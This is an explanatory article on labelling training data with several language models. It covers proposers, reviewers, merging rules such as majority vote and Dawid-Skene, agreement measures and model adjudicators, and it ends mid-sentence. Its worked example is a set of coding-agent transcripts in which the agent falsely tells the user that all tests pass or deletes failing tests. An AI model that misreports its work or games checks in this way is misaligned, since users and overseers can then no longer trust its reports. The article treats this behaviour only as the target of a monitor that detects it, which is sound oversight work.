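# Labelling Training Data with Several Language Models: Proposers, Reviewers and the Risks of Model-Made Labels

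## What is a proposer and reviewer pipeline, and how does one work?

After training a language model on raw text, developers train it further on examples labelled with judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether a step in a proof is wrong. They use the same kind of examples to train safety classifiers, which screen a model's output, and reward models, which score it during training. People used to supply nearly all of these judgments, but other language models now supply many of them. Because a single model makes many mistakes, developers often ask several models and then check the result.

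In a proposer and reviewer pipeline, several models, called proposers, each read an item and suggest a label for it. A merging rule or another model combines the suggestions into one label. A reviewer can then keep, change or reject that label, and the result goes into the training set.

### What a label is and what it does

A label, or annotation, is a judgment attached to an item of data. Items with their labels form supervision data, and the model that learns from them is the student. During training, the student makes a prediction for an item, and an algorithm measures how far the prediction is from the label, then adjusts the student to reduce the difference. For a yes-or-no label y (1 or 0) and a predicted probability p of "yes", the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. If the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction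 of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The formula uses only the label and the prediction, so a wrong label pushes the student towards the wrong answer.

The simplest kind of label is the classifier label, which puts an item in a category. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) sorted German TikTok comments into "anti-immigrant" and "not anti-immigrant" by asking whether each comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment is anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes, so one that attacks a government's border policy without hostility to migrants is labelled "not anti-immigrant".

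A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used such labels to train an assistant to be harmless (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. If one answer recommends an app for this and the other declines and explains why, the label marks the second as better. The researchers train a preference model on many such labels so that it can score any single answer, then use reinforcement learning to move the assistant towards answers that score well.

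Step-by-step correctness labels are used for models that grade reasoning while it is still in progress. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each prefix, meaning the question plus all the steps so far, because the correctness of a step has no clear meaning once an earlier step is false. A prefix gets 0 if it has no errors and 1 if it has any. A five-step solution that first goes wrong at step three gets 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so the labels record where the first error is.

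A label can also mark a passage. When a model solves a problem, its written reasoning may contain false starts that a student model shouldn't learn. In the AllSpark Team's *ROSS* (2026), a language model reads a successful solution and selects the passages worth imitating. A separate judge checks the selection, and if it finds an error, another model call corrects the boundaries. Training keeps the whole solution as context but computes the loss only on the marked words. In one sample, the task is to express 250,000 as a percentage of 20,000. The solution first reverses the two numbers and considers 8%, then reaches the correct answer of 1,250%. Labels of this kind let the student model learn the derivation without the false start.

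*ROSS* also measured how much the marks contribute. The starting model averaged 58.40% over six benchmarks. Further training on all the model-written text in the selected solutions raised the average to 58.49%, and training on the same solutions with the marks in place raised it to 62.20%.

### From double annotation to AI feedback

Long before language models, the standard way to label data carefully was to have two annotators label every item independently and a senior colleague or small expert team settle their disagreements. Corpus linguists built large collections of annotated text this way in the early 2000s, and some had a rule-based program label the text first for people to correct. Current pipelines keep much of this structure but use language models in roles that people used to fill.

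The first model-made labels used to train assistants were preference labels. Earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback typically used tens of thousands of human preference labels. *Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model. Bai and colleagues wrote about ten principles, and a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. They then trained the preference model on a mix of these choices and human preference labels for helpfulness.

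They made the change partly because supervision by AI might keep pace with systems that reach or exceed human ability, and partly because a developer who changed the objective would no longer have to collect fresh human labels. They first tested whether models could judge, using 438 comparisons. Large models that wrote out their reasoning did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They also warned that the method automates decisions further and may well obscure them.

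Price has driven much of the spread since then. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, or about 8.3 cents each, and $28 for labels by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 25,974 comments, or about a tenth of a cent each. Classifiers trained on the model-labelled set beat classifiers trained on the 3,800 human-labelled comments reserved for training. Because the model-labelled set was also much larger, the comparison shows what each sum bought but not whether model labels are better than the same number of human labels.

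Human labels can also cost more than the posted rate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the pronoun "they", crowdworkers' labels nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

In the same study, people needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or roughly a minute each, while a model took seconds to minutes per item. The model is not always faster on a single item, but it can run around the clock, and many copies can run at once. Once models make the first draft, human checking takes up most of the remaining time. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that model labelling and human verification took 24 hours, about 21 of them for verification, compared with an estimated 69 hours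 by hand.

The saving also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction. The highest is more than three times what Hakimi and colleagues paid people per comment. Using three proposers and a reviewer means paying for four readings of every item.

### The stages in order

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent working on programming tasks. An agent is a model that acts through tools, here by editing files and running commands, and each transcript records its actions and its closing message to the user. In 1,000 of the transcripts, the agent falsely claims success in that message. For example, it says that all tests pass when the log shows two failures or no test run. Nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain these claims, and the developer needs a label on every transcript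 to train a monitor, a small model that flags them.

The pipeline starts with written guidelines, which settle questions such as whether "this should work now" counts as a claim of success and how to label an agent that ran the tests after deleting the ones that failed. A model receives these guidelines as its prompt, and the form of the question can matter as much as its content. When Hakimi and colleagues asked people for one overall verdict in a pilot, agreement was only slightly better than chance. Splitting the verdict into two questions raised agreement to a moderate level. Given the same set of comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 7,847 as anti-immigrant when asked the single question and 5,651 when asked the two questions.

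Next, the team chooses which items to label. A random draw of 500 transcripts would contain only about 50 false claims, so teams often filter or enrich the pool. Hakimi and colleagues used a cheaper model to cut 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 that seemed to concern immigration. To test the filter, they had GPT-5.2 label 500 of the discarded comments. It found no reference to immigration in any of them, though they note that a human check would be stronger. At this stage the team also sets aside some items for careful human labelling, and later measures the other labels against these gold labels.

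The proposers label each item from the same instructions, without seeing one another's answers. If one proposer could read another's label, they might agree only because one copied the other. Labelling separately prevents copying, but models can still make the same mistakes.

Proposals can be compared only if they refer to the same thing. This is easy to ensure for yes-or-no labels but harder for passages, because one proposer may quote the sentence "all tests pass" and another the whole closing paragraph. *ROSS* has the model copy the beginning and end of each passage word for word, and a program searches for those words in the source. If they are missing or occur more than once, the proposal is invalid. Proposals can also fail to match when models make up their own category names. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*,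 let models invent categories for unusual computer code and found both "hardware description" and "HDL programming" used for similar things.

A merging rule reduces the matched proposals to one label by majority vote, averaging or a more elaborate method. In *Wnuan* (2026), a project on answering questions from a company's internal documents, two models grade each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. A third model grades the answer only if the first two differ, and the median is the final grade.

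Some pipelines then review the proposed labels. *StepSafe* (2026), which labels agents' steps for safety, uses a single proposer and a separate verifier model. The verifier accepts the label, revises it with a stated reason, or rejects it as unsupported. A program then checks, among other things, that all quoted evidence appears in the record. Steps without a defensible label are left out of the data.

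Escalation sends some items to a more reliable and more expensive labeller, usually a person. Disagreement between models is a common trigger. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which concerns company reports and the international accounting standards, used three models to label 20,000 items. The 8,839 items they disagreed on went to human annotators, and the 11,161 unanimous items went to training without human review. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed video-moderation system that instead accepts a single model's label when the model is highly confident and otherwise brings in a person. If the person disagrees with the model, a second person casts the deciding vote.

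How much human work remains depends on the task. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, no items needed a person when the task was to decide whether a piece of code was JavaScript. A third of the items did when there were five fixed categories, and about two thirds did when the categories were open.

If transcripts go to a person only when the models disagree, a false claim that every proposer misses won't be escalated. An audit can catch such errors by having people check a random sample of finished labels, including those on which all the models agreed. Yuan and colleagues include such checks, and their results show why they are needed. On the open-category task, only 83.6% of the labels that passed without human review were correct.

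The last step is release, ideally with a record for each item of which model version proposed what, under which prompt, and who changed it. Such records are easy to lose. For example, the 221,294 rows in the final training file in *Wnuan* do not include the generator's version or the full history of the run that produced them. If one version turns out to be faulty, nobody can identify its rows from the file alone.

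### Who sees what

The roles differ in the information available to each.

| Role | Sees | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The raw item and the guidelines | A suggested label |
| Reviewer | The raw item and an existing label, sometimes with the reasons for it | The label kept, changed or rejected |
| Adjudicator | The raw item and several proposals | The final label |

The names that papers give participants do not always match these roles. The human annotators in *IFRS Compliance Verification* join after the models have disagreed, but they are further proposers because they cannot see the models' labels. The people who carry out "human review" for Yuan and colleagues are adjudicators because they see every model's answer and reasoning, and where the models diverge. The verifier in *StepSafe* is a reviewer that receives the evidence and the candidate label but not the proposer's reasoning.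 Such restrictions matter because an earlier label can bias a later judgment towards it.

### Three pipelines from late 2026

In *ROBOJUDGE*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score computer-generated videos of robots and human hands at work. Each video gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for physical plausibility and one for whether the action follows the instruction. Three models from different companies scored each of the 12,351 training videos, and the average of their scores became a draft. Human annotators then corrected the draft and wrote short notes on the evidence, and GPT-5.5 turned the notes into structured explanations.

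The 800 test videos went through a slower process, in which one person labelled each video, a second person reviewed the label, and an expert made the final decision. The annotators had first practised on four rounds of 100 videos. Over those rounds, agreement within one point between pairs of annotators rose from 76.2% to 92.1%, and exact agreement rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, so even trained people gave different scores nearly half the time.

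The student model's scores correlated with the human test scores at 0.401 before training and 0.719 after. The test labels did not start from model drafts, so the gain cannot come merely from the student reproducing the tendencies of the three drafting models.

Averaging the models' answers always produces a draft, even when the answers are far apart, but the rule in *NightIQA* (Tian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) can leave a field empty. Four models from different providers received the same prompt and filled in the same form for 1,769 night photographs with faults such as noise, blur and bad exposure. Annotators saw a suggestion for a field only if at least three of the four models agreed, so they had none for the fields where the models split, which are presumably the harder ones. People then checked every image, sent disagreements to a senior annotator, and put a random 10% through a second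 audit. Tian and colleagues also sorted the photographs into 334 clusters of similar scenes and kept each cluster whole when splitting the data into training and test sets, so that the student could not score well by recognising a scene.

In both of these designs, models propose labels and people correct them. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with human labels instead. Its dataset covers requests to an assistant, often with images, and proposed answers to them. Each item is labelled allow, warn, review (meaning ask for verification) or refuse. Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each item without model help and without seeing each other's choice, and a language model assessed the same item separately. The two people disagreed on 4,032 of 27,819 items. On another 932 they agreed but the model did not, and those items also went to adjudication, whereas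 plain double annotation would have treated them as settled.

For each disputed item, a sixth person and a second language model each wrote a proposed resolution. The three annotators who had not labelled the item then voted between the proposals without knowing who had written which. Hiding the authorship keeps voters from favouring a proposal because a senior colleague wrote it, or dismissing one because a machine did. The design is also labour-intensive, since every item needs two human readings, and 4,964 items, nearly 18%, needed a further person's proposal and three votes.

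### Precision, recall and kappa

Accuracy is a poor measure when a labeller is looking for something rare. In the invented case, a labeller that never flags anything is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, so it is 90% accurate but finds no false claims. Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a false claim, and recall is the share of all transcripts with false claims that get flagged. Suppose a proposer flags 800 transcripts and 720 of them contain a false claim. Its precision is 720/800, or 90%, and its recall is 720/1,000, or 72%. A monitor trained on these labels would learn from the 80 wrong flags to accuse honest agents, and from the 280 misses to let false claims pass.

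Both measures require gold labels. Agreement between two labellers does not, and for that reason teams often report it first. Raw agreement flatters labellers on rare categories, though, because two of them can agree most of the time simply by rarely flagging anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

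Suppose two proposers each flag 10% of the transcripts and agree on 95% of them. If they flagged at random at that rate, both would flag a given transcript with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Out of 10,000 transcripts, each proposer would flag 1,000, of which the other would also flag 750 and pass 250.

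The annotators in He and colleagues' study agreed less often, on 85.51% of items, but their kappa is higher, at 0.755. They chose among four actions, none of which was as common as "no false claim" is among the transcripts. The two published figures imply a chance agreement of only about 41%.

The labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. Some of the 750 transcripts that both proposers flag may come from honest agents, and both proposers may have missed the same false claims.

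## Which rule should merge the proposals?

A lenient merging rule keeps more of the proposers' correct flags than a strict one, but also more of their mistakes. For yes-or-no labels from a few models of similar quality, a plain majority vote is a good default. Weighted rules are worth the extra work when the models differ a lot in quality and the developer can measure the difference. Voting works worst on labels with several parts, where another model that rereads the item can do better.

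### Union and agreement

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts contain a false claim of success. Suppose two proposers each have a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% on honest transcripts, and that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. Either one alone would flag 800 of the false claims and 450 of the 9,000 honest transcripts.

The union rule flags a transcript if either proposer does. Both proposers miss a false claim with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the union catches the other 96%, or 960. Both pass an honest transcript with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the union wrongly flags the other 9.75%, or about 878. The agreement rule flags a transcript only if both proposers do. It catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the false claims, or 640, and wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the honest transcripts, or about 23.

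| Rule | False claims caught | Honest transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| Union of two | 960 | 878 | 52% |
| Agreement of two | 640 | 23 | 97% |
| Majority of three | 896 | 65 | 93% |

The union suits a pipeline that checks flags before training. A reader would check 1,838 transcripts instead of 10,000 and could recover 96% of the false claims. Without that check, nearly half of the monitor's examples of false claims would come from honest agents.

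*Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (Beckh, Heuser and Rüping, 2025) tested the union rule on real hospital records, where the task was to find every word that supports a given billing code. The study combined ten small models that differed only in their random starting point. Average recall rose from 0.60 for one model to 0.87 for the union, while precision fell from 0.70 to 0.49. The union left little extra text to check, since the ten models together marked only 10 or 11 tokens (words or parts of words) in records of about 6,000. The recall figures rest on only 17 test cases. The combined recall is also far lower than it would be if the models made independent errors, since ten such models with 60% recall each would together miss almost nothing.

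*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) shows that checking the union of proposals can recover errors. The study pooled 834 sections of medical answers to find factual errors. On most of these sections, human annotators had disagreed with one another or with a language model. In 389 sections, only the model had flagged an error, so a vote among the human annotators would have discarded them all. Adjudicators judged that most of the 834 sections did contain errors.

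Agreement suits a developer who needs clean positive examples and can tolerate losing some. But if the pipeline labels everything else "honest", 360 false claims enter the training data as examples of honest reports. It is safer to keep an item only if both proposers flag it or both pass it. In the example, that drops 1,175 disputed transcripts and leaves 8,825, of which only about 63 have a wrong label. It also removes 320 false claims from the data, and with real proposers these would tend to be the subtle ones that are most important to show a monitor.

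A team can easily overlook the correct items lost by requiring proposers to agree, because people usually check only items that some proposer suggested. *ABCD-LINK* (2025), which labels links between passages in different documents, avoided this problem by having people label every link in about a tenth of two collections. On that fully labelled set, requiring agreement lowered recall so much that it no longer beat the language-model method on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

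### Majority and weighted votes

With three independent proposers of the same quality, a majority vote catches 896 false claims and wrongly flags about 65 honest transcripts. It beats a single proposer on both counts, which neither the union nor the agreement of two proposers can do. Five proposers would catch 942 and wrongly flag about 10.

Real models don't always follow this arithmetic. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared model labels for harmful election-related posts with the majority view of three crowdworkers. A vote of three models generally matched that majority better than single models did, especially when the models came from different families. A vote of five matched it slightly less well than a vote of three. Extra models help little if they repeat the same mistakes, and they can make the result worse if they are less accurate than the first three.

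*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that majority voting assumes all labellers are equally reliable and err at random. An accuracy-weighted vote drops the assumption of equal reliability. If a proposer has recall r and false alarm rate f, its flag multiplies the odds of a false claim by r/f, and its pass multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). Suppose a strong proposer with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags a transcript, while two weak proposers, each with 60% recall and a 20% false alarm rate, pass it. If the odds start at 1 to 9, the strong proposer's flag multiplies them by 95, and each weak proposer's pass halves them. The final odds are about 2.6 to 1, or a 73% chance of a false claim, even though the majority passed the transcript.

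A developer can estimate the rates directly from gold labels. Without gold labels, a developer can score each proposer by how often it agrees with the consensus, but each proposer's own votes help determine that consensus. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this method with simulated annotators, some of them adversarial. With three annotators, the weighted vote gave the same results as a plain majority. Each annotator supplied a third of the votes in the consensus used to score it, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, so even the adversarial annotators received nearly full weight.

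### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard way to estimate reliability without gold labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records in which any entry could be wrong and nobody knew the true answer. Their model gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how likely each answer is for each true category. For yes-or-no labels, the table reduces to a recall and a false alarm rate. The estimation runs in a loop:

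1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common each category is and what each labeller's confusion matrix looks like.
3. Use these numbers to recalculate the probability of each category for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

p_i(k) ∝ π_k × C₁(k, l_i1) × C₂(k, l_i2) × …,

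where π_k is the share of items in category k, l_im is labeller m's answer for item i, and C_m(k, l) is the probability that labeller m answers l when the truth is k. Suppose two of the three equal proposers flag a transcript. The product for "false claim" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128, and for "honest" it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0021. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives an 86% chance of a false claim.

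Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption as an answer depending on the item only through its true label. That rules out cases such as a cleverly worded false claim that is hard for every proposer. If three proposers make the same mistakes, the loop counts their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence and overestimates the reliability of all three.

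The loop also needs enough labellers. According to *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), with J labellers and K categories there are (JK + 1)(K − 1) numbers to estimate. For two proposers giving yes-or-no labels, that is five. Their answers form only four combinations, and the shares of those combinations must add up to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers. Many different sets of error rates then fit equally well. A third proposer raises both counts to seven. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models. It set the starting values from 400 human labels and built in a preference for high accuracy, and its results depend on those choices.

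The gain can be large when the assumptions roughly hold. In the retail simulation, Dawid-Skene beat majority voting by six to seven points of accuracy. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern that a single weight per annotator cannot express. Simulations probably overstate the gain, though, because real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same hard items. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a plain majority vote across its eleven language models and cites earlier findings that simple voting beats Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

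### A crowd of small models

In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, Liu and Hou (2026) compared ten rules for merging labels from twelve open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models sorted segments of research abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding and other. Liu and Hou used GPT-4's labels as the correct answers for a new dataset of 12,277 segments from 1,500 papers, so the results on that dataset measure how closely the merged labels match GPT-4's.

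A second dataset, which came with crowdworkers' labels, allows a better comparison. The best single small model labelled 81.6% of segments correctly and GPT-4 83.6%, but majority voting reached only 78.1% and Dawid-Skene 78.3%. Five of the twelve models scored below 61%, and each of their votes counted as much as the best model's in the majority vote. Dawid-Skene did badly on the "other" category, with an F1 of 0.25 against 0.60 for the majority vote. When a category has few examples, Dawid-Skene has little data for estimating the error rates of twelve models.

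Three rules tied for the top score of 84.0%, including Wawa, which weights each labeller by how often it agrees with the majority. Weighting by agreement didn't help with three simulated annotators, but with twelve or more voters, each one has much less influence on the consensus used to set its weight. Liu and Hou describe the merged results as combining the models' labels with the crowdworkers', so the small lead over GPT-4, 0.4 points, can't be attributed to the models alone.

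Some pipelines also use the merged probability, for example to decide which labels to trust. The natural confidence of a majority vote is its share of the votes. For two flags out of three, that is 67%, which is underconfident compared with the 86% calculated above. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found the same underconfidence across 39 sets of human labels, and found that Dawid-Skene tends to be overconfident. They then had eleven language models label 800 pairs of sentences that already had human labels from an earlier dataset. For the human crowd, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.9 points with majority voting and 6.8 with Dawid-Skene. For the models, it was 1.5 points with majority voting and 8.9 with Dawid-Skene. Shared errors among the models may explain this reversal, because Dawid-Skene would treat each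 repeat of the same mistake as new evidence.

### Voting first and paying for the rest

A vote can also decide which items to send to a more expensive model. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoAnnotator, a system in which three small classifiers of roughly 100 million parameters vote on each item. If they disagree too much, a large language model labels the item. After every 2,000 such items, the system trains the small classifiers further on the large model's labels.

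Lu and colleagues tested the system on three datasets of toxic language and three of sentiment. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the large model, average accuracy on toxicity was 77.56%, compared with 71.35% for GPT-3.5-turbo alone. The system called the large model 18,942 times for 48,475 items, and in a separate test on 1,000 items it cut the cost by 74%. On sentiment, accuracy rose from 69.10% to 73.12%. A vote of four commercial models needed four calls for every item and was less accurate on both tasks, with 74.54% on toxicity and 72.14% on sentiment.

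These gains depend on the settings. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy was 73.3% with two classifiers, 78.6% with three, and 76.3% with four or five. Retraining after every 1,000 items instead of 2,000 lowered it from 78.6% to 73.9%. Lu and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on this dataset and also included it in their main results, so part of the gain there may come from that choice. Changing the large model moved the averages by less than two points. Sending the disputed items to people instead of a model raised the averages to 88.31% on toxicity and 81.76% on sentiment, so the quality of the fallback labeller matters a lot.

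### Passages and tuples

A vote works only if several proposers can give the same answer. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) explains that identical answers become rare once there are many possible labels. When the label is a passage, every choice of first and last word makes a different label. For a tuple, which is a label with several fields, the number of possible labels is the number of options for each field multiplied together.

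In an example from Braylan and colleagues' *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024), one annotator marks "I was fired from work" and another marks "fired from work". An exact comparison finds no agreement. A strict word-by-word vote keeps only the words that both marked, "fired from work". Word votes can also leave fragments that no annotator would have chosen, and in an earlier study that the paper cites, they did significantly worse than a model built for text sequences. Braylan and colleagues instead define a distance between labels. In its simplest form, their method picks the proposal with the smallest average distance from the others, so the result is always a label that an annotator gave.

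*UniCoRn* (2026) keeps every passage that either model selects, but lets a student model give more weight to those that both select. A passage gets weight 2 if both models select it and weight 1 if only one does. If one model's passage contains the other's, the shared part gets weight 2 and the rest gets weight 1. The shared part must be at least four words long and occur only once in the document, so that a common phrase doesn't count as agreement.

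For tuples, the result depends heavily on how the rule matches them. One laptop review says the computer is great for playing videos on a television. Three models extracted the target "computer", the opinion "great" and a positive sentiment, but they assigned different categories to the target, including "laptop, general" and "multimedia device, operating performance". The gold category is "laptop, operating performance".

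- Exact matching groups only identical tuples. It finds three different answers with one vote each and outputs nothing.
- Overlapping matching groups tuples if the sentiments are the same and both the targets and the opinions share a word. It then outputs the most common version, here with "laptop, general".
- Field-by-field matching lines up similar tuples and votes on each field separately. The category is a three-way tie, so the rule takes the choice of the highest-ranked model, again "laptop, general".

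Free-text explanations can't be merged by voting, even field by field. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) therefore takes a weighted vote on the verdict and uses the whole explanation from the highest-weighted model that voted for the winning verdict. This avoids splicing together reasons from different models.

### A model as adjudicator

A fourth method uses a model as an adjudicator. For the laptop review, the adjudicator read the text and all three proposals and wrote the right answer, "laptop, operating performance", a category that no proposer had given. The example comes from *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026), which compares adjudication with the three kinds of voting.

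Negi and colleagues used groups of three models at each of three sizes, about 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The models labelled laptop and restaurant reviews with triplets (target, opinion, sentiment) and, in a harder task, with quadruples that add a category. An automatic method wrote each model's prompt and chose 5 to 15 labelled examples for it. In each group, the model that labelled development data best also served as the adjudicator, with a separate prompt. They acknowledge that it could therefore favour its own proposals. The voting rules kept a tuple if at least two of the three models supported it.

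The scores count a tuple as correct only if it matches the human label exactly, which is harsh. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) gives the example of a predicted passage that contains the whole gold passage and is nine-tenths correct by word count. Exact matching gives it zero for both precision and recall. We can still use the scores to compare rules, as in these results for restaurant reviews with the largest models. The triplet column covers one of the three restaurant sets.

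| Rule | Triplets, F1 | Quadruples, precision | Quadruples, recall | Quadruples, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.67 | 29.37 | 27.51 | 28.41 |
| Exact voting | 68.99 | 45.76 | 19.43 | 27.28 |
| Overlapping voting | 66.69 | 26.66 | 21.51 | 23.81 |
| Field-by-field voting | 66.57 | 28.01 | 26.64 | 27.31 |
| Model adjudicator | 69.27 | 41.12 | 39.95 | 40.53 |

Exact voting behaves like the agreement rule, with high precision and low recall. On triplets, the gain in precision often outweighs the loss in recall. With the smallest models, exact voting raised precision on one restaurant set from 62.43% to 75.00% and lowered recall only from 70.81% to 67.25%, which gave it the best F1 of any rule on that set. With the largest models, exact voting and the adjudicator each came first on two of the four triplet sets, but their leads were small. In statistical tests, neither was significantly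 better than the best single model on any of the four. A developer with one clearly better model may gain little on such a task by adding two others and a merging rule.

The adjudicator had the highest F1 on quadruples at every model size and in both domains. Its biggest gain over the best single model was 12.12 points, on restaurant reviews with the largest models. Most of that gain came from the category field, where F1 rose from 54.91 to 71.75, while the score for the opinion words hardly changed. The adjudicator had both a new prompt and the other models' proposals, so its gains may come from seeing the proposals, from a second reading with a different prompt, or from both. A model trained on human labels for the task still did far better, with an F1 of 60.60.

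The adjudicator can also make labels worse. The 14-billion-parameter adjudicator scored about 2 to 5 points below the best single model on all four triplet sets. On one restaurant set, exact voting on the same proposals beat the best single model by 2.6 points, so poor proposals do not explain the drop. Negi and colleagues suspect that the adjudicator did worse because it lacked the long reasoning phase that the other two had. When they substituted the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, F1 on that restaurant set rose from 61.65 to 66.46. The explanation may be incomplete, because the 14-billion-parameter model improved the restaurant quadruples by 8.62 points.

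Negi and colleagues also found that, with the largest models, the adjudicator copied 95.8% of its triplets from a proposer, recombined fields from different proposals in 0.6%, and wrote something new in 3.6%. For quadruples, the shares were 53.1%, 13.6% and 33.3%. Of the copied quadruples, 40% were correct, compared with 17% of the recombined ones and 12% of the new ones. The new quadruples included 84 correct ones that no vote could have produced and 627 wrong ones.

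Some of these errors are easy to catch. In one review, a customer wrote that an order "arrived so fast", and the adjudicator kept the target "delivery", a word that is not in the review. The guidelines for triplets require words from the text, so a program that searches for each extracted term would reject the label. A text search cannot detect a wrong category, so finding one requires rereading the item.

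## Does review by another model improve labels?

Review by another model improves a set of labels if the reviewer corrects more errors than it introduces. Review tends to help when many labels are wrong and the reviewer is good at the task. When most labels are already right, even a fairly careful reviewer can make the set worse.

### Gains and losses

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong labels and spoils a share s of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

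ec − (1 − e)s.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, and the reviewer corrects half of those and spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The gain is small because there are nine times as many right labels as wrong ones, so spoiling 5% of the right labels nearly cancels out correcting half of the wrong ones. The same reviewer's effect depends heavily on the labels it receives, as these figures for 10,000 labels show.

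| Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 350 | +11.5 points |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | +0.5 points |
| 5% | 250 | 475 | −2.25 points |

Review breaks even when the share of wrong labels is e = s/(c + s), which is about 9.1% for this reviewer. Below that share, review introduces more errors than it corrects. If every round of review had the same two rates, the share of wrong labels would settle at about 9.1% over repeated rounds, and adding more rounds would not lower it further.

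For a yes-or-no label, spotting a mistake is enough to correct it. With more categories, the reviewer also has to choose the right replacement, or the label will still be wrong. If the reviewer ignores the existing label and always writes its own answer, the final labels are only as accurate as the reviewer's answers. For the final labels to be more accurate than either model's own, the reviewer has to keep the proposer's label unless it has a good reason to change it.

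A developer can estimate c and s by running the reviewer on gold items, but small gains are hard to detect. On 500 items, 10% of them initially mislabelled, the reviewer above would correct about 25 labels and spoil 22 or 23, a difference that chance could easily reverse.

### Reviewing the flagged transcripts

In the transcript example, at least one of two proposers flagged 960 of the 1,000 false claims of success, along with 878 honest transcripts. Suppose a reviewer reads these 1,838 transcripts, keeps 95% of the correct flags and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. That leaves 912 false claims and about 176 honest transcripts. Precision rises from 52% to 84%, and recall falls from 96% to 91%. Nearly half of the original flags were wrong, so the reviewer removes about 702 wrong flags while losing 48 correct ones.

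The reviewer sees only flagged transcripts, so it can't catch the 40 false claims that neither proposer flagged. Sending it the other 8,162 transcripts could make the labels worse. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the 8,122 honest ones, it would add 81 bad flags while catching at most 40 false claims.

The money might be better spent on a third proposer. A majority vote of three independent proposers caught 896 false claims with only 65 wrong flags, giving up a little recall for a lot of precision. But it needs 30,000 readings, while two proposers and a reviewer of the flags need 21,838.

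### Listing candidates, then checking each one

In image tagging, a model can likewise first list the objects that might be in a picture and then check them one at a time. Xie, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human labels for 80 kinds of object. Their labeller was Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads both images and text.

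When given the whole list of categories and asked which ones were in the picture, the model found most of the objects but added others that weren't there. It writes its answers one after another, each depending on the ones before. If an object is small or partly hidden, the model tends to rely on which objects usually appear together, and in one street scene it added a bus. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for every category produced fewer false tags but more missed objects, and took 80 questions per picture.

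Their system, TagLLM, uses the list to propose and the yes-or-no question to check:

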